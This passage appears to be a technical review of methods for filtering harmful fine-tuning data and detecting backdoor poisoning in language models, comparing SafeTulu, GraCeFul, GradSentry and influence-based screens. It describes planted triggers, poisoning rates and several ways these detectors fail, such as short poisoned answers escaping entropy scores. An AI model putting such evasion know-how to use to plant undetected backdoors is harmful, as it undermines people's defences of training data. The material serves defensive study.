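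The weak result for He and colleagues' method is surprising given their experiments on Alpaca. The method may have done poorly because it used one average for thousands of different harms. The task was also different, since the method had to identify 188,000 rows to remove instead of 100 rows to train on. The two methods differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether subtracting refusals helps or hurts at this scale.

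The judge did poorly, but at a budget of 20% most of its removals were probably random. A rating from 0 to 5 produces many ties, and Reddy and colleagues randomly broke ties at the cutoff. The judge removed almost the same share, between 15.4% and 15.7%, of seven very different kinds of data, including code, tables, science and three collections of maths problems. Reddy and colleagues take the similar rates across the maths collections as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the examples in these seven kinds of data received the lowest rating, and a random draw then removed about 15.5% of them. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 got a higher rating, and roughly three-quarters of the judge's removals were random.

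The results at smaller budgets fit this explanation. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5% of the data gave an attack success rate of 36.3% with the judge and 35.0% with gradients. At 10%, the rates were 35.0% and 33.7%, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.2 points. The two filters are therefore about equally good at finding the first 10%. Gradients do better between 10% and 20%, where no examples the judge rated unsafe were left but the gradient score still ranked the remaining data. A judge with a finer scale, or with instructions to look for data that weakens refusals, would make the comparison fairer.

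Removing more data undid the gain. With 40% removed, the rate was 39% for gradient filtering and 43% for the judge's filter, compared with 38% for unfiltered data. Reddy and colleagues suggest that once a filter has removed the harmful examples, it starts to remove ones that support safety. A screener therefore can't reduce the risk simply by choosing a stricter cutoff, and would have to train and attack several models to find a good cutoff.

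Sometimes removing the highest-scoring examples barely helps. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7B OLMo model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they deleted the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores and trained again. EKFAC influence scores, like the other methods they tried, generally did no better than random deletion. They suspect that the model had already learned most of these behaviours before fine-tuning, so almost any chat data would bring them out. If so, even a perfect ranking of the examples wouldn't help to remove those behaviours.

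EKFAC did little better when the source of the problem was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples with the highest influence scores eliminated 71% of the bad ones but lowered the rate only to 12.2%, compared with 13.9% after random removal. The remaining 1,751 bad examples were evidently enough to cause most of the misalignment. SafeTulu's advantage over random removal therefore may not hold for other data or behaviours.

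### What the filter removed

Rosser and Lee could reliably filter out only one behaviour, refusal. A safety filter that deletes refusals could therefore make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and SimpleLoRIF deletes many. Tulu 3 contains two collections that train a model to handle harmful requests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The filter removed 39% of the first and 41% of the second, twice the average removal rate for the dataset. One removed example is a one-sentence refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Jiao and colleagues found the same error in their test, and it could explain why filtering 40% of the data brought the attack success rate back up.

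SafeTulu was safer than Tulu 3 despite these losses, so enough refusals must have remained, or the removed ones were not very useful. The filter kept a longer refusal from WildJailbreak that declines to help organise a dogfight and suggests legal ways to spend time with dogs. The examples it removed from this collection were on average 21% shorter than those it kept, so the filter may tend to remove curt refusals. Training a model on a version of SafeTulu that left both collections intact would show whether the deletions made the model worse, but Reddy and colleagues did not do this.

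Reddy and colleagues looked for traits that the removed examples share. In a collection of maths problems solved with Python code, examples with an error message from a failed program were 1.7 times as likely to be removed as the average example. Simple requests to write a Python function, in another collection, were also 1.7 times as likely to be removed. The filter removed word problems solved by adding and subtracting more often than problems in algebra and calculus. They suggest that direct answers to direct requests may train a model to comply at once, which would fit the lists that He and colleagues found. The two studies differ on maths, though. Maths was one of the two most prominent formats among the rows selected from Alpaca, but all three maths collections in Tulu 3 lost less than the average 20%.

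Reddy et al. stress that these traits are only correlated with high scores. He et al. tested a trait directly by rewriting random answers as lists and training on them. A similar test here would be to delete only the examples with Python errors, train on the rest, and see whether the model becomes harder to attack. Until someone runs this test, we can't rule out that the error messages just occur in examples that scored high for another reason.

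Some of the traits may also come from the target set. English conversations were 1.5 times as likely as average to be removed from WildChat, a collection of real user chats, and 1.7 times as likely in Aya, a multilingual collection. Reddy and colleagues find this odd because other researchers have reported that training on other languages can weaken safety. They suggest that Tulu 3's data may be unusually clean. But SafeRLHF is in English, and English training examples would resemble it more closely whether or not they do any harm. Reddy and colleagues used no other target set, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Recomputing the scores with the same unsafe responses translated into another language would test this directly.

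## Detecting backdoors from the shape of gradients

A target set is of little use against backdoors. A backdoor can teach a model any behavior the attacker chooses, such as inserting a link, switching languages or giving a wrong label, so a screener can't collect examples of it beforehand. Some methods instead look for signs that poisoned examples might share regardless of the behavior they teach. The gradients of poisoned examples may form a separate cluster or spread over unusually many directions, or the examples' influence on the model may not depend on a text's meaning.

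### Clustering by frequency

A backdoor teaches a model to give the same output to any question that contains the trigger. This rule is simpler than what an ordinary dataset teaches, which is to give many different answers to many different questions. Earlier research found that models learn such simple rules faster, and that the difference is visible when one breaks a model's input-output behaviour down into slow and fast waves. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied a similar analysis to gradients in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, which introduced a method called GraCeFul.

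It uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. The transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, ranging from one that is constant along the list (the lowest frequency) to one that changes sign at every step. Apart from scaling, it turns the pair (5, 3) into the sum, 8, and the difference, 2.

GraCeFul computes each example's gradient for the output layer and converts it to frequencies along both rows and columns. It keeps the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which for Llama-2-7B leaves about 2 million numbers out of 131 million. It then reduces each example to its position along 32 directions in which the examples differ most. Finally, it clusters the examples into two groups by the angles between these 32-number vectors and discards the smaller group.

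It is not obvious why frequencies should help. Neighbouring tokens in a vocabulary are mostly unrelated, as are neighbouring entries of a hidden state, so a low-frequency component of the gradient matrix has no clear meaning. The full transform also leaves the angles between gradients unchanged, so any benefit must come from the part that GraCeFul keeps. That part may simply work as a compressed copy of the gradient, like the random projections in SimpleLoRIF. Wu and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms, but report no test of the method without the transform.

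The experiments with GraCeFul used four question-answering datasets with a tenth of the examples poisoned. Without a filter, three attacks on Llama-2-7B succeeded between 82% and 99% of the time. GraCeFul caught between 87% and 100% of the poisoned examples, and the attack success rate fell to zero in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack. Adapter gradients from the last layer worked about as well as those from the output layer, but with adapter gradients from the first layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

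The main comparison was with CUBE, an older method that trains the model on the suspect data for one pass, then clusters its last hidden states and discards the outliers. CUBE caught every poisoned example but also discarded many clean ones. On WebQA, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 38–39% after CUBE, 45–46% after GraCeFul and 46–48% without a filter. On another dataset, filtering took 114 minutes with CUBE and 40 with GraCeFul.

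GraCeFul always splits the data into two groups and discards one, so it discards clean examples if the data contains no poison. Zhao and colleagues found that it kept only 52% of a clean version of WebQA. If more than half of the examples are poisoned, it keeps the wrong group. *ProtegoFed*, which uses the same frequency transform in federated learning, also warns that clustering gives biased results when examples are few or the groups are very unequal.

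Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more failures when they tested GraCeFul independently in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*. They poisoned between 1% and 5% of the examples in two Chinese-English translation datasets, which they had to cut to 10,000 examples each, partly because GraCeFul would otherwise run out of memory. In three of six settings, GraCeFul caught at least 97% of the poisoned examples and stopped the attack. In the other three, it caught 34%, 49% and 84%, and the attacks still succeeded 87%, 79% and 62% of the time, respectively.

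Chen and colleagues' own method uses no gradients. It compares each response with the output of a small translation model, selects the responses that disagree, and clusters them by the words they contain. Poisoned responses all contain one of a few fixed malicious sentences, so they form tight clusters. In the same six settings, the method caught at least 97% of the poisoned responses with practically no false alarms, and no attack succeeded.

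### Scoring each gradient by its entropy

Zhao and colleagues avoid clustering altogether. Their method, GradSentry, gives each example a score that depends only on its own gradient and measures how evenly the gradient is spread over its singular directions. It takes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$ of the output-layer gradient and divides each by their sum, so that they add up to 1:

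$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{16}\sigma_l}$$

The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

$$\bar H = \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j\log p_j}{\log 16}$$

The score is 0 if only one of the 16 singular values is nonzero, and 1 if all 16 are equal. The three small matrices from the beginning illustrate this with 2 singular values instead of 16. $M_1$ has singular values 5 and 0 and scores 0, $M_2$ has 5 and 5 and scores 1, and $M_3$ has 5 and 1 and scores 0.65. Multiplying a gradient by a constant doesn't change its score, so the score doesn't depend on the size of the proposed weight change.

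To save time, GradSentry uses only an eighth of the raw gradient's rows and an eighth of its columns. Each row belongs to one token of the vocabulary, so for Llama-2 this keeps only the first 4,000 of 32,000 tokens, mostly common words and fragments. Any other word in an answer affects the score only through the probabilities that the model gave to those 4,000 tokens at that word's position. GraCeFul also keeps an eighth in each direction, but it does so after the transform, when every number combines information from the whole matrix.

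GradSentry chooses the cutoff between clean and poisoned examples from the scores themselves. It places a small bell curve at each example's score and adds the curves to get a smooth distribution. For $N$ examples whose scores have standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, each curve has width $1.06\,\hat\sigma N^{-1/5}$. The method then finds the peaks nearest to 0 and to 1, puts the cutoff at the lowest point between them, and flags every example that scores above it. If there are no two clear peaks, as may happen when the data is clean, it uses a fixed cutoff of 0.7.

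Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already knows, so its gradient lies along a few directions that are already prominent in the weights. A poisoned example's gradient spreads over more directions, they argue, because the model has to learn the normal answer to the question and, at the same time, the link between the trigger and the malicious output.

This explanation is plausible but not well tested. All of Zhao and colleagues' attacks add the same invitation to click on a malicious link, which also makes the answer much longer, and length alone can raise the entropy. The attacks differ only in the trigger, which is either a rare token such as "cf", the biblical style, a sentence about having watched a film, or separate trigger words in two parts of the prompt.

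The output-layer gradient has no separate components for the prompt tokens, so the four attacks give the screen almost the same input. The experiments therefore test one planted output on several datasets and show little about attacks that plant a different output.

### Results on four datasets

Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with the same four datasets, each with 3,401 to 5,000 training questions, a tenth of them poisoned. GradSentry caught every poisoned question in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. The attack success rate was zero in each, compared with between 50% and 99.5% without a filter.

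They summarise precision and recall in one number, F1, which is high only if both are:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

With a recall of 100%, an F1 of 70% means that a little over half of the flagged examples are really poisoned.

| | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 89–100% | 98–100% |
| F1 on WebQA | 70–73% | 94–95% | 49–53% |
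| F1 on the other three datasets | 97–100% | 99–100% | 31–71% |
| Clean data kept when there is no poison, average | 97.17% | 79.37% | 73.38% |
| The same, worst dataset | 89.36% | 52.46% | 56.76% |

GraCeFul is thus the more precise filter when a tenth of the data is poisoned. It missed some poisoned examples, but the attack success rate was still zero in 15 of the 16 settings and 0.3% in the other. GradSentry's false alarms also did little harm. On WebQA, the model's accuracy with filtering stayed within about two points of its accuracy without it.

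GradSentry has a clearer advantage when the share of poisoned examples is far from 10%. Zhao and colleagues varied the share from 1% to 90%, and GradSentry's recall stayed at 100%. When more than half of the data was poisoned, its F1 averaged 98.8%, while the two clustering methods fell to 50% or less. At 5% or below, GradSentry still did much better than the clustering methods, but its F1 averaged only 82%, because a similar number of false alarms lowers precision more when there are fewer poisoned examples to find.

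WebQA was the hardest dataset because its clean examples vary more in entropy and some score as high as the poisoned ones. The best cutoff was about 0.82 on WebQA and about 0.75 on the other datasets. The fixed cutoff of 0.7 is lower than both, which may explain why GradSentry discarded more than a tenth of WebQA when it contained no poison. The best cutoff also varied between models on a single dataset, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to about 0.80 for Pythia-6.9B.

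Setting the cutoff automatically can fail completely in other layers. With gradients from a middle MLP layer, GradSentry's F1 was 18.18%, the same as flagging every example when a tenth are poisoned. With the best possible cutoff, the same layer reached an F1 of 95%. The scores separated poisoned from clean examples well, but the automatic procedure put the cutoff in the wrong place. Someone screening data normally doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so they couldn't have corrected the cutoff.

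Zhao and colleagues also report that the method works for full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. Recall and F1 are identical for the two because the screening gradient is the same, so only the attack success rates, which were zero in both cases, are separate evidence. Tests on six other models are more informative, and in all of them the poisoned examples again had higher entropy than the clean ones.

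GradSentry also caught all the poisoned examples in a test against an attacker who knew how it works. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test the strongest attacks they could think of, and they limit their claim accordingly.

### Inverting the meaning of the test inputs

Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, examines an example's effect on the model's answers rather than the shape of its gradient. A training example that teaches a model to call warm film reviews positive should make the label "positive" more likely for a warm test review, and less likely if the review's meaning is inverted. A poisoned example that teaches the model to answer "positive" whenever the text mentions James Bond should have the same effect on both versions. Li therefore computes each training example's influence score twice, on the original test inputs and on inverted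 ones, and flags examples whose influence is strong and stays the same.

To test this, Li fine-tuned T5-small, a very small language model, on 50,000 examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of them, Li had replaced people's names with "James Bond" and set the label to positive. Li inverted each test input by writing "Sorry, NOT" before it and exclamation marks after it. The method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned. A random 653 would have contained about 13 poisoned examples.

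Even this weak result depended on knowing the trigger, because Li chose the 100 test inputs that contained the most trigger words. A screener who doesn't know the trigger could not do this, yet Li presents the method as needing no knowledge of the attack.

Li then combined six transformations, including negations, paraphrases and swapping words for their opposites. On 1,000 film reviews, of which 33 were poisoned, results were much better:

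| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag examples whose influence varies most between transformations | 100% | 66% | 79.5% |
| Flag examples that look suspicious under several kinds of transformation | 91% | 100% | 95.2% |

After Li removed 50 flagged examples and retrained the model, it labeled texts positive about as often as a model trained on clean data did. The detection also generalized to new kinds of transformation. When Li set the cutoffs on two kinds and tested on a third, F1 averaged 86%.

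There are two reasons to doubt these numbers. First, the original idea was that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the meaning changes, but the first rule in the table does nearly the opposite and flags the examples whose influence changes most. Li's explanation is that the transformations interact with the trigger in different ways, which may be true. Second, the reported accuracy for the second rule is 95.0%, but a rule that has no false alarms and misses 3 of 33 poisoned examples would classify 99.7% of 1,000 examples correctly.

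Results on other models were mixed. Li fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-weight coding model on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths problems, after replacing 1% of the answers with a fixed sentence about James Bond. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100. Removing those 100 and retraining eliminated the planted answer, although about 60 poisoned examples must have remained. Li did not remove 100 random examples for comparison, so retraining itself may have had an effect.

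Li did not have enough memory to run the combined method on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. A simple cutoff on the influence score caught all the poisoned examples, with a precision of 5.9%. Since 5% of the examples were poisoned, the cutoff must have flagged about 85% of the dataset.

The method also can't screen data before training, because it computes influence in a model that has already learned the backdoor. It is slow too, taking up to four hours on one A100 processor to score 1,000 examples under six transformations, even for T5-small. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model about a hundred times larger, so it could score a million examples in 6 to 14 hours.

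### Finding 250 examples in a million

In all these experiments, at least 1% of the data was poisoned, but an attacker may need far less. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

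They found a similar result in fine-tuning. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In the smallest dataset, though, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the size of the training steps.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that it mostly tested simple, low-stakes backdoors. It is unclear whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as planting flaws in code. But the finding is good reason to test screens on small numbers of poisoned examples in large datasets, and Anthropic calls for defences that work in such cases.

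Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has a million examples and 250 of them are poisoned. Suppose also that GradSentry catches all 250 and wrongly flags 2.83% of the clean examples, its average on data without poison. The number of false alarms is

$$999{,}750 \times 0.0283 \approx 28{,}300$$

The screener ends up with about 28,500 flagged examples, of which fewer than one in a hundred are poisoned. The false alarm rate makes a big difference, and it varied widely between the four datasets:

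| False alarm rate | Measured on | Clean examples flagged | Share of flagged examples that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | FreebaseQA and CoQA | 600 | 29% |
| 0.58% | NQ | 5,800 | 4% |
| 2.83% | average of all four | 28,300 | 0.9% |
| 10.64% | WebQA | 106,400 | 0.2% |

The false alarm rate would have to be 0.025% for half of the flagged examples to be poisoned. A fine-tuning dataset of a million examples usually mixes code, conversation, maths and other material, so its clean gradients probably vary more than those of any of these datasets, which all consist of short factual answers.

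How much 28,300 false alarms matter depends on what the screener does with them. Deleting them would remove less than 3% of the data, far less than the 20% that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3, but it could still do harm if the false alarms are concentrated in one useful kind of example. Reading them all would take one person about 12 working weeks at a minute each, and a reader might not recognise a subtle backdoor. The flags are also little help in telling whether an attack took place, because a clean dataset would produce nearly as many.

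The assumption that GradSentry catches all 250 is also optimistic. In the sparsest datasets Zhao and colleagues tested, one example in a hundred was poisoned, compared with one in 4,000 here. So few poisoned examples might not form a visible second peak in the distribution of scores, and GradSentry would then use its fixed cutoff, which works better for some models and datasets than others. GraCeFul would do even worse. It would have to compare about 500 billion pairs of examples, and the smaller of its two groups would almost certainly reflect some ordinary difference, such as code versus prose.

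A second check on the flagged examples could remove many of the false alarms. Flagging raises the share of poison about 35-fold, from 0.025% to 0.9%, which makes a repeated phrase or a tight cluster easier to notice. Chen and colleagues added a rough filter before the clustering step in their text method because they had found that a low share of poison blurs the clusters. Nobody has yet tried this with an entropy filter as the first step.

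## When low rank hides what an example contains

GradSentry flags an example when its gradient is spread evenly over many singular directions. Some gradients have too few directions to be flagged, regardless of the example's content. This can happen when the answer is short, the adapter has only four columns, or the storage format keeps only one direction. In the last layers, the gradient also blends the whole prompt into a few vectors, which hides individual words.

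### Short answers have a maximum score

The output-layer gradient is a sum of one outer product per trained-on token, so an answer of $T$ tokens gives it at most $T$ nonzero singular values. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. With $T$ shares of $1/T$ each, it is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac1T\log\frac1T=\log T$$

GradSentry divides the entropy by $\log 16$, so for answers of up to 16 tokens

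$$\bar H \le \frac{\log T}{\log 16}$$

GradSentry uses only an eighth of the gradient's rows and columns, but the limit still holds because deleting rows or columns can't raise the rank.

| Trained-on tokens | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.580 |
| 6 | 0.646 |
| 7 | 0.702 |
| 8 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 16 or more | 1 |

When GradSentry finds no clear gap in the scores, it falls back on a cutoff of 0.7, which lets through every answer of six tokens or fewer, harmful or not. Most short answers score well below the maximum for their length because their tokens contribute unequally to the gradient. For example, if one of six singular values is ten times as large as each of the others, the score is 0.42.

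A set of $16^s$ equally strong directions would produce a score of $s$, so a cutoff of 0.7 corresponds to about seven directions.

### Do GradSentry's results partly measure answer length?

The four question-answering datasets in GradSentry's experiments have very short answers, averaging between 4.8 and 5.6 tokens according to Wu and colleagues, who used the same datasets earlier. The planted invitation to click on a link adds roughly a dozen tokens. A typical clean answer therefore can't score much above 0.6, while a typical poisoned one can score up to 1. If the loss covers only the answer, a filter that counted tokens might do nearly as well as GradSentry on this data.

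The best cutoffs fit this suspicion. On three of the datasets they are close to 0.755, which corresponds to about eight equally strong directions, so every clean answer of up to eight tokens falls below them automatically. On WebQA, clean and poisoned scores overlap more. Its training prompt calls for a list of all relevant answers, and some questions presumably have many, so some clean answers would be long. FreebaseQA uses the same prompt without the overlap, perhaps because its trivia questions mostly have one answer.

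All this is an inference that depends on prompt masking, or leaving the prompt out of the loss. If the loss included the prompt, $T$ would grow by the length of the input, which averages between 73 and 467 tokens, and the limit would never matter. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues say whether they mask prompts.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of other weight matrices offer a clue, because masking the prompts limits the rank in only some of them. These are the F1 scores for Llama-2-7B:

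| Matrix | Positions that contribute if prompts are masked | F1 with automatic cutoff | F1 with best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | answer | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Last MLP (three matrices) | answer | 99.2–99.5% | 99.6–99.9% |
| Last attention, query and output | answer | 98.9% | 98.9–99.1% |
| Last attention, value | prompt and answer | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| Last attention, key | prompt and answer | 19.4% | 83.7% |
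| Middle MLP (three matrices) | prompt and answer | 18.2% | 91.5–95.4% |

GradSentry works almost perfectly on the matrices where answer length limits the rank. On the key matrix and the middle MLP, its automatic cutoff does little or no better than flagging everything, which gives 18.2%. We would expect this if Zhao and colleagues mask the prompts and answer length accounts for much of the score. Without masking, every position would contribute to all these matrices, and the large difference between the query and key matrices of the same layer would be harder to explain.

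The last column is evidence that the effect doesn't come from the limit alone. With the best cutoff, the middle MLP separates poisoned from clean examples quite well, even though far more than 16 tokens contribute to its gradients. Length could still matter there, since a longer answer sends more errors back through the model. The best cutoff also differs between models on the same answers. Different tokenizers explain some of that difference, but the models' predictions probably matter too.

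In the test against an informed attacker, Zhao and colleagues put harmless sentences before the question and kept only the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer. But they left the planted sentence whole, so the poisoned answers were still much longer than the clean ones. GradSentry caught all the poisoned answers. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal is intrinsic to backdoors, but a length effect would produce the same result.

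Zhao and colleagues don't report a length-matched control, which would help show whether GradSentry is only detecting long answers. They could add a harmless sentence to some clean answers to make them as long as the poisoned ones, then compare the two groups' scores. If the scores are about the same, GradSentry is detecting length. That would be a serious problem on ordinary instruction data, where many clean responses are hundreds of tokens long. The very low false alarm rates on three of the datasets come from answers of about five tokens.

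### One hidden state for the whole prompt

When the loss covers a single token, the output-layer gradient is one outer product:

$$G=(p-e_y)\,h^\top$$

Its singular value decomposition returns both vectors, apart from their sign and length. But the model predicts the answer from the hidden state $h$ after attention has mixed the whole prompt into it, so $h$ is not a list of the input tokens.

Suppose attention combines three tokens, represented by the vectors $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The result is

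$$0.5\,(2,0)+0.3\,(0,2)+0.2\,(1,1)=(1.2,\,0.8)$$

A prompt with only the first two tokens, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, gives exactly the same vector, so no analysis of the later gradient could show whether the third token was there.

Real hidden states have thousands of entries, so exact coincidences are unlikely, but near-coincidences are enough to hide a trigger. Suppose a trigger word changes the final hidden state from $h$ to $0.98h+0.2u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $h$ and both have length 1. If the answer and the model's prediction stay the same, the error vector does too, and the gradients with and without the trigger have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The gradients for different questions with the same answer would normally differ by more than that.

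Longer answers don't solve this. An eight-token answer gives the output layer eight hidden states, but each blends the prompt with the answer up to that point. This may also be why the harmless sentences in Zhao and colleagues' test made so little difference. They say the sentences add gradients in normal directions, but when the prompt is masked from the loss, a prompt token adds no separate term to the output-layer gradient and can only alter the hidden states slightly.

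### What rank-one storage leaves out

Compression can also remove directions that the gradient does have. Suppose an example's gradient has a benign part of size 10 and a harmful part of size 3:

$$G = 10\,u_1v_1^\top + 3\,u_2v_2^\top$$

All four vectors have length 1. The errors $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular, and so are the hidden states $v_1$ and $v_2$. This makes 10 and 3 the singular values. The best rank-one approximation keeps the largest singular value and drops the rest, leaving $10\,u_1v_1^\top$. It preserves

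$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+3^2}=\frac{100}{109}\approx 92\%$$

of the squared size and none of the harmful part. By the usual measure of compression error, no other rank-one matrix does better. That measure counts only how large a direction is, while a screener may care most about a small one.

The loss affects comparisons with known harm. Suppose a target example has the gradient $10\,u_1v_1^\top+6\,u_2v_2^\top$, and a clean example has only the benign part.

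| | Cosine similarity to target, full gradients | After rank-one storage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful example | 0.97 | 1 |
| Clean example | 0.86 | 1 |

Before compression, the harmful example is closer to the target. After compression, all three gradients point the same way, so the screener can't identify the harmful one.

SimpleLoRIF, the method Reddy and colleagues used to filter Tulu 3, stores one outer product per matrix, so it can lose a harmful part in this way. The harmful part disappears completely only if, in all of the many matrices, it is the smaller part and is perpendicular to the larger part on both sides. If the two parts share a hidden state $v$, the gradient is $(10u_1+3u_2)v^\top$, which already has rank one, so storing one outer product loses nothing.

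Which part is larger depends on how well the model predicts each token. If a response agrees to a dangerous request that the model would probably have refused, its opening words cause large errors and may dominate the gradient. If the model predicts the harmful words well but the formatting poorly, the formatting may dominate. SimpleLoRIF made the trained models harder to attack, so it evidently kept some useful signal, but this result doesn't show how much signal it lost.

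### Adapters with only four columns

With LoRA at rank 4, the gradient of $B$ has four columns and so at most four singular values. If its entropy score were normalized for 16 values, it couldn't exceed $\log 4/\log 16=0.5$. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the score to this case, but it performed poorly, with F1 between 20% and 67% across six adapter matrices, even using the best possible cutoff for each.

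Wu and colleagues' clustering method, GraCeFul, did much better than Zhao and colleagues' entropy score on one of these matrices, the adapter for the last layer's value matrix. The entropy score reached an F1 of at most 21.5% there, barely better than flagging everything. With GraCeFul, all three attacks on FreebaseQA failed. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was between 62.6% and 63.6%, about the same as without a filter, so GraCeFul can't have removed much useful data.

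The likely reason is that the gradient of $B$ shortens only the hidden states and keeps the error vectors at full length. All the poisoned answers contain the same planted sentence, so their error vectors have much in common, and the gradients can cluster by direction. An entropy score reduces the gradient's 16,384 entries to four singular values, which contain no information about the gradient's direction.

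A narrow matrix can still make gradient directions useless. Clustering failed on adapter gradients from the first layer. Zhao and colleagues' entropy score also failed there, with a best F1 of about 20%. The planted sentence is also easy to cluster by direction, because it is identical in every poisoned example.

### Does the output layer block useful errors?

The output layer is another bottleneck for gradients. Godey and Artzi measured a 95–99% loss of gradient norm there, which they argue slows training and can even make simple patterns impossible to learn.

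A small example shows what happens to the lost part. Take the error $(0.7, 0.2, -0.9)$ from earlier, where the third token is correct, and a model whose hidden state is a single number $h$. Let the output matrix be $W=(1,1,0)^\top$, so that $h$ raises the scores of the first two tokens and doesn't affect the third. The error splits into two perpendicular parts:

$$(0.7,\,0.2,\,-0.9)=(0.45,\,0.45,\,0)+(0.25,\,-0.25,\,-0.9)$$

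Multiplying the second part by $W^\top$ gives zero, so only the first part reaches the lower layers. Training changes those layers to lower the scores of the first two tokens. The entire $-0.9$ for the correct token is in the second part, so it doesn't reach the lower layers. But the gradient of the output matrix is the full error times $h$, so training still adjusts that matrix to raise the correct token's score.

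Godey and Artzi's main evidence for harm comes from eight models with about two billion weights and the same six lower layers. They varied the rank of the output layer from 32 to 4,096 and trained each model on 11 billion tokens. The model with rank 4,096 reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the full training run. They also trained smaller models on an artificial language in which each text repeats one symbol. When the language had 131,072 symbols, the models failed to learn it, although a transformer can represent such a simple rule.

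Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, confirms the loss of gradient norm but disputes these conclusions. A lower-rank output layer changes the errors that reach the lower layers, but it also changes what the model can predict. To separate the effects, Murugan kept the ordinary output layer and its exact weight updates, and reduced only the rank of the errors sent to the lower layers. In a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 and hidden states of 96 numbers, averaged over five runs, the results were:

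| Change | Increase in validation loss |
|---|---|
| Halve the rank of the errors sent back | 0.059 |
| Halve the rank of the output layer itself | 0.180 |

Most of the harm from the lower-rank output layer therefore came from something other than the reduced errors. In a smaller model, Murugan also removed the perpendicular part of the error from the output layer's own update, which raised the loss by 0.625, more than any other change in that model. This part of the error doesn't reach the lower layers, but it is evidently important for training the output layer.

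The failure on the artificial language could also be explained by too few independent examples, without any bottleneck. Godey and Artzi estimated that their models saw each symbol about 300 times, but they counted every repetition within a text. Murugan calculates that, with 64 repetitions per text, each symbol occurred in only about five independent texts. In a simpler version of the task, Murugan varied the repetition while keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Accuracy was 100% with no repetition and 26.6% with 64 repetitions per text.

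Murugan gives strong evidence about what Godey and Artzi's experiments fail to isolate, but weak evidence about large models, because the largest model tested had only 2.26 million weights and trained on 1.23 million tokens. Murugan also tried several ways of sending the missing error to the lower layers. None reliably improved on ordinary, well-tuned training, though a better way might exist.

The loss of norm matters for screening because the output layer's gradient keeps the model's full error, while the adapters receive only the part that gets through the output layer. The output layer's gradient is therefore a good place to look for unusual text. But in their LoRA experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained only the adapters and froze the output layer, so the gradient they used for screening describes a change that training never made. In these experiments, that gradient reflects how the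 text differs from the model's predictions more than how training would change the weights.

A large loss of norm also doesn't necessarily hide the text of a single example. An answer of 50 tokens has at most 50 error vectors, and a hidden state with 4,096 entries can represent 50 linearly independent vectors. The output layer shortens the error vectors and changes their direction, but usually leaves them independent. The attack in *DAGER* relies on this independence to recover text from lower layers of models in which the loss of norm is severe.

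### Different updates can have the same shape

If the singular values of a gradient are a poor guide to its content, those of the finished weight change may be too. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, tested this by fine-tuning two small models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code and text with scrambled word order. These are whole fine-tuning runs, so the results apply only indirectly to single examples.

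One of Altaf's measures is stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 for a rank-one matrix such as $M_1$, 2 for $M_2$, whose singular values are both 5, and 1.04 for $M_3$, whose singular values are 5 and 1. Altaf divides the stable rank by the highest possible rank to compare matrices of different sizes.

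| Trained on | Stable rank, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Stable rank, SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled text | 0.042 | 0.009 |
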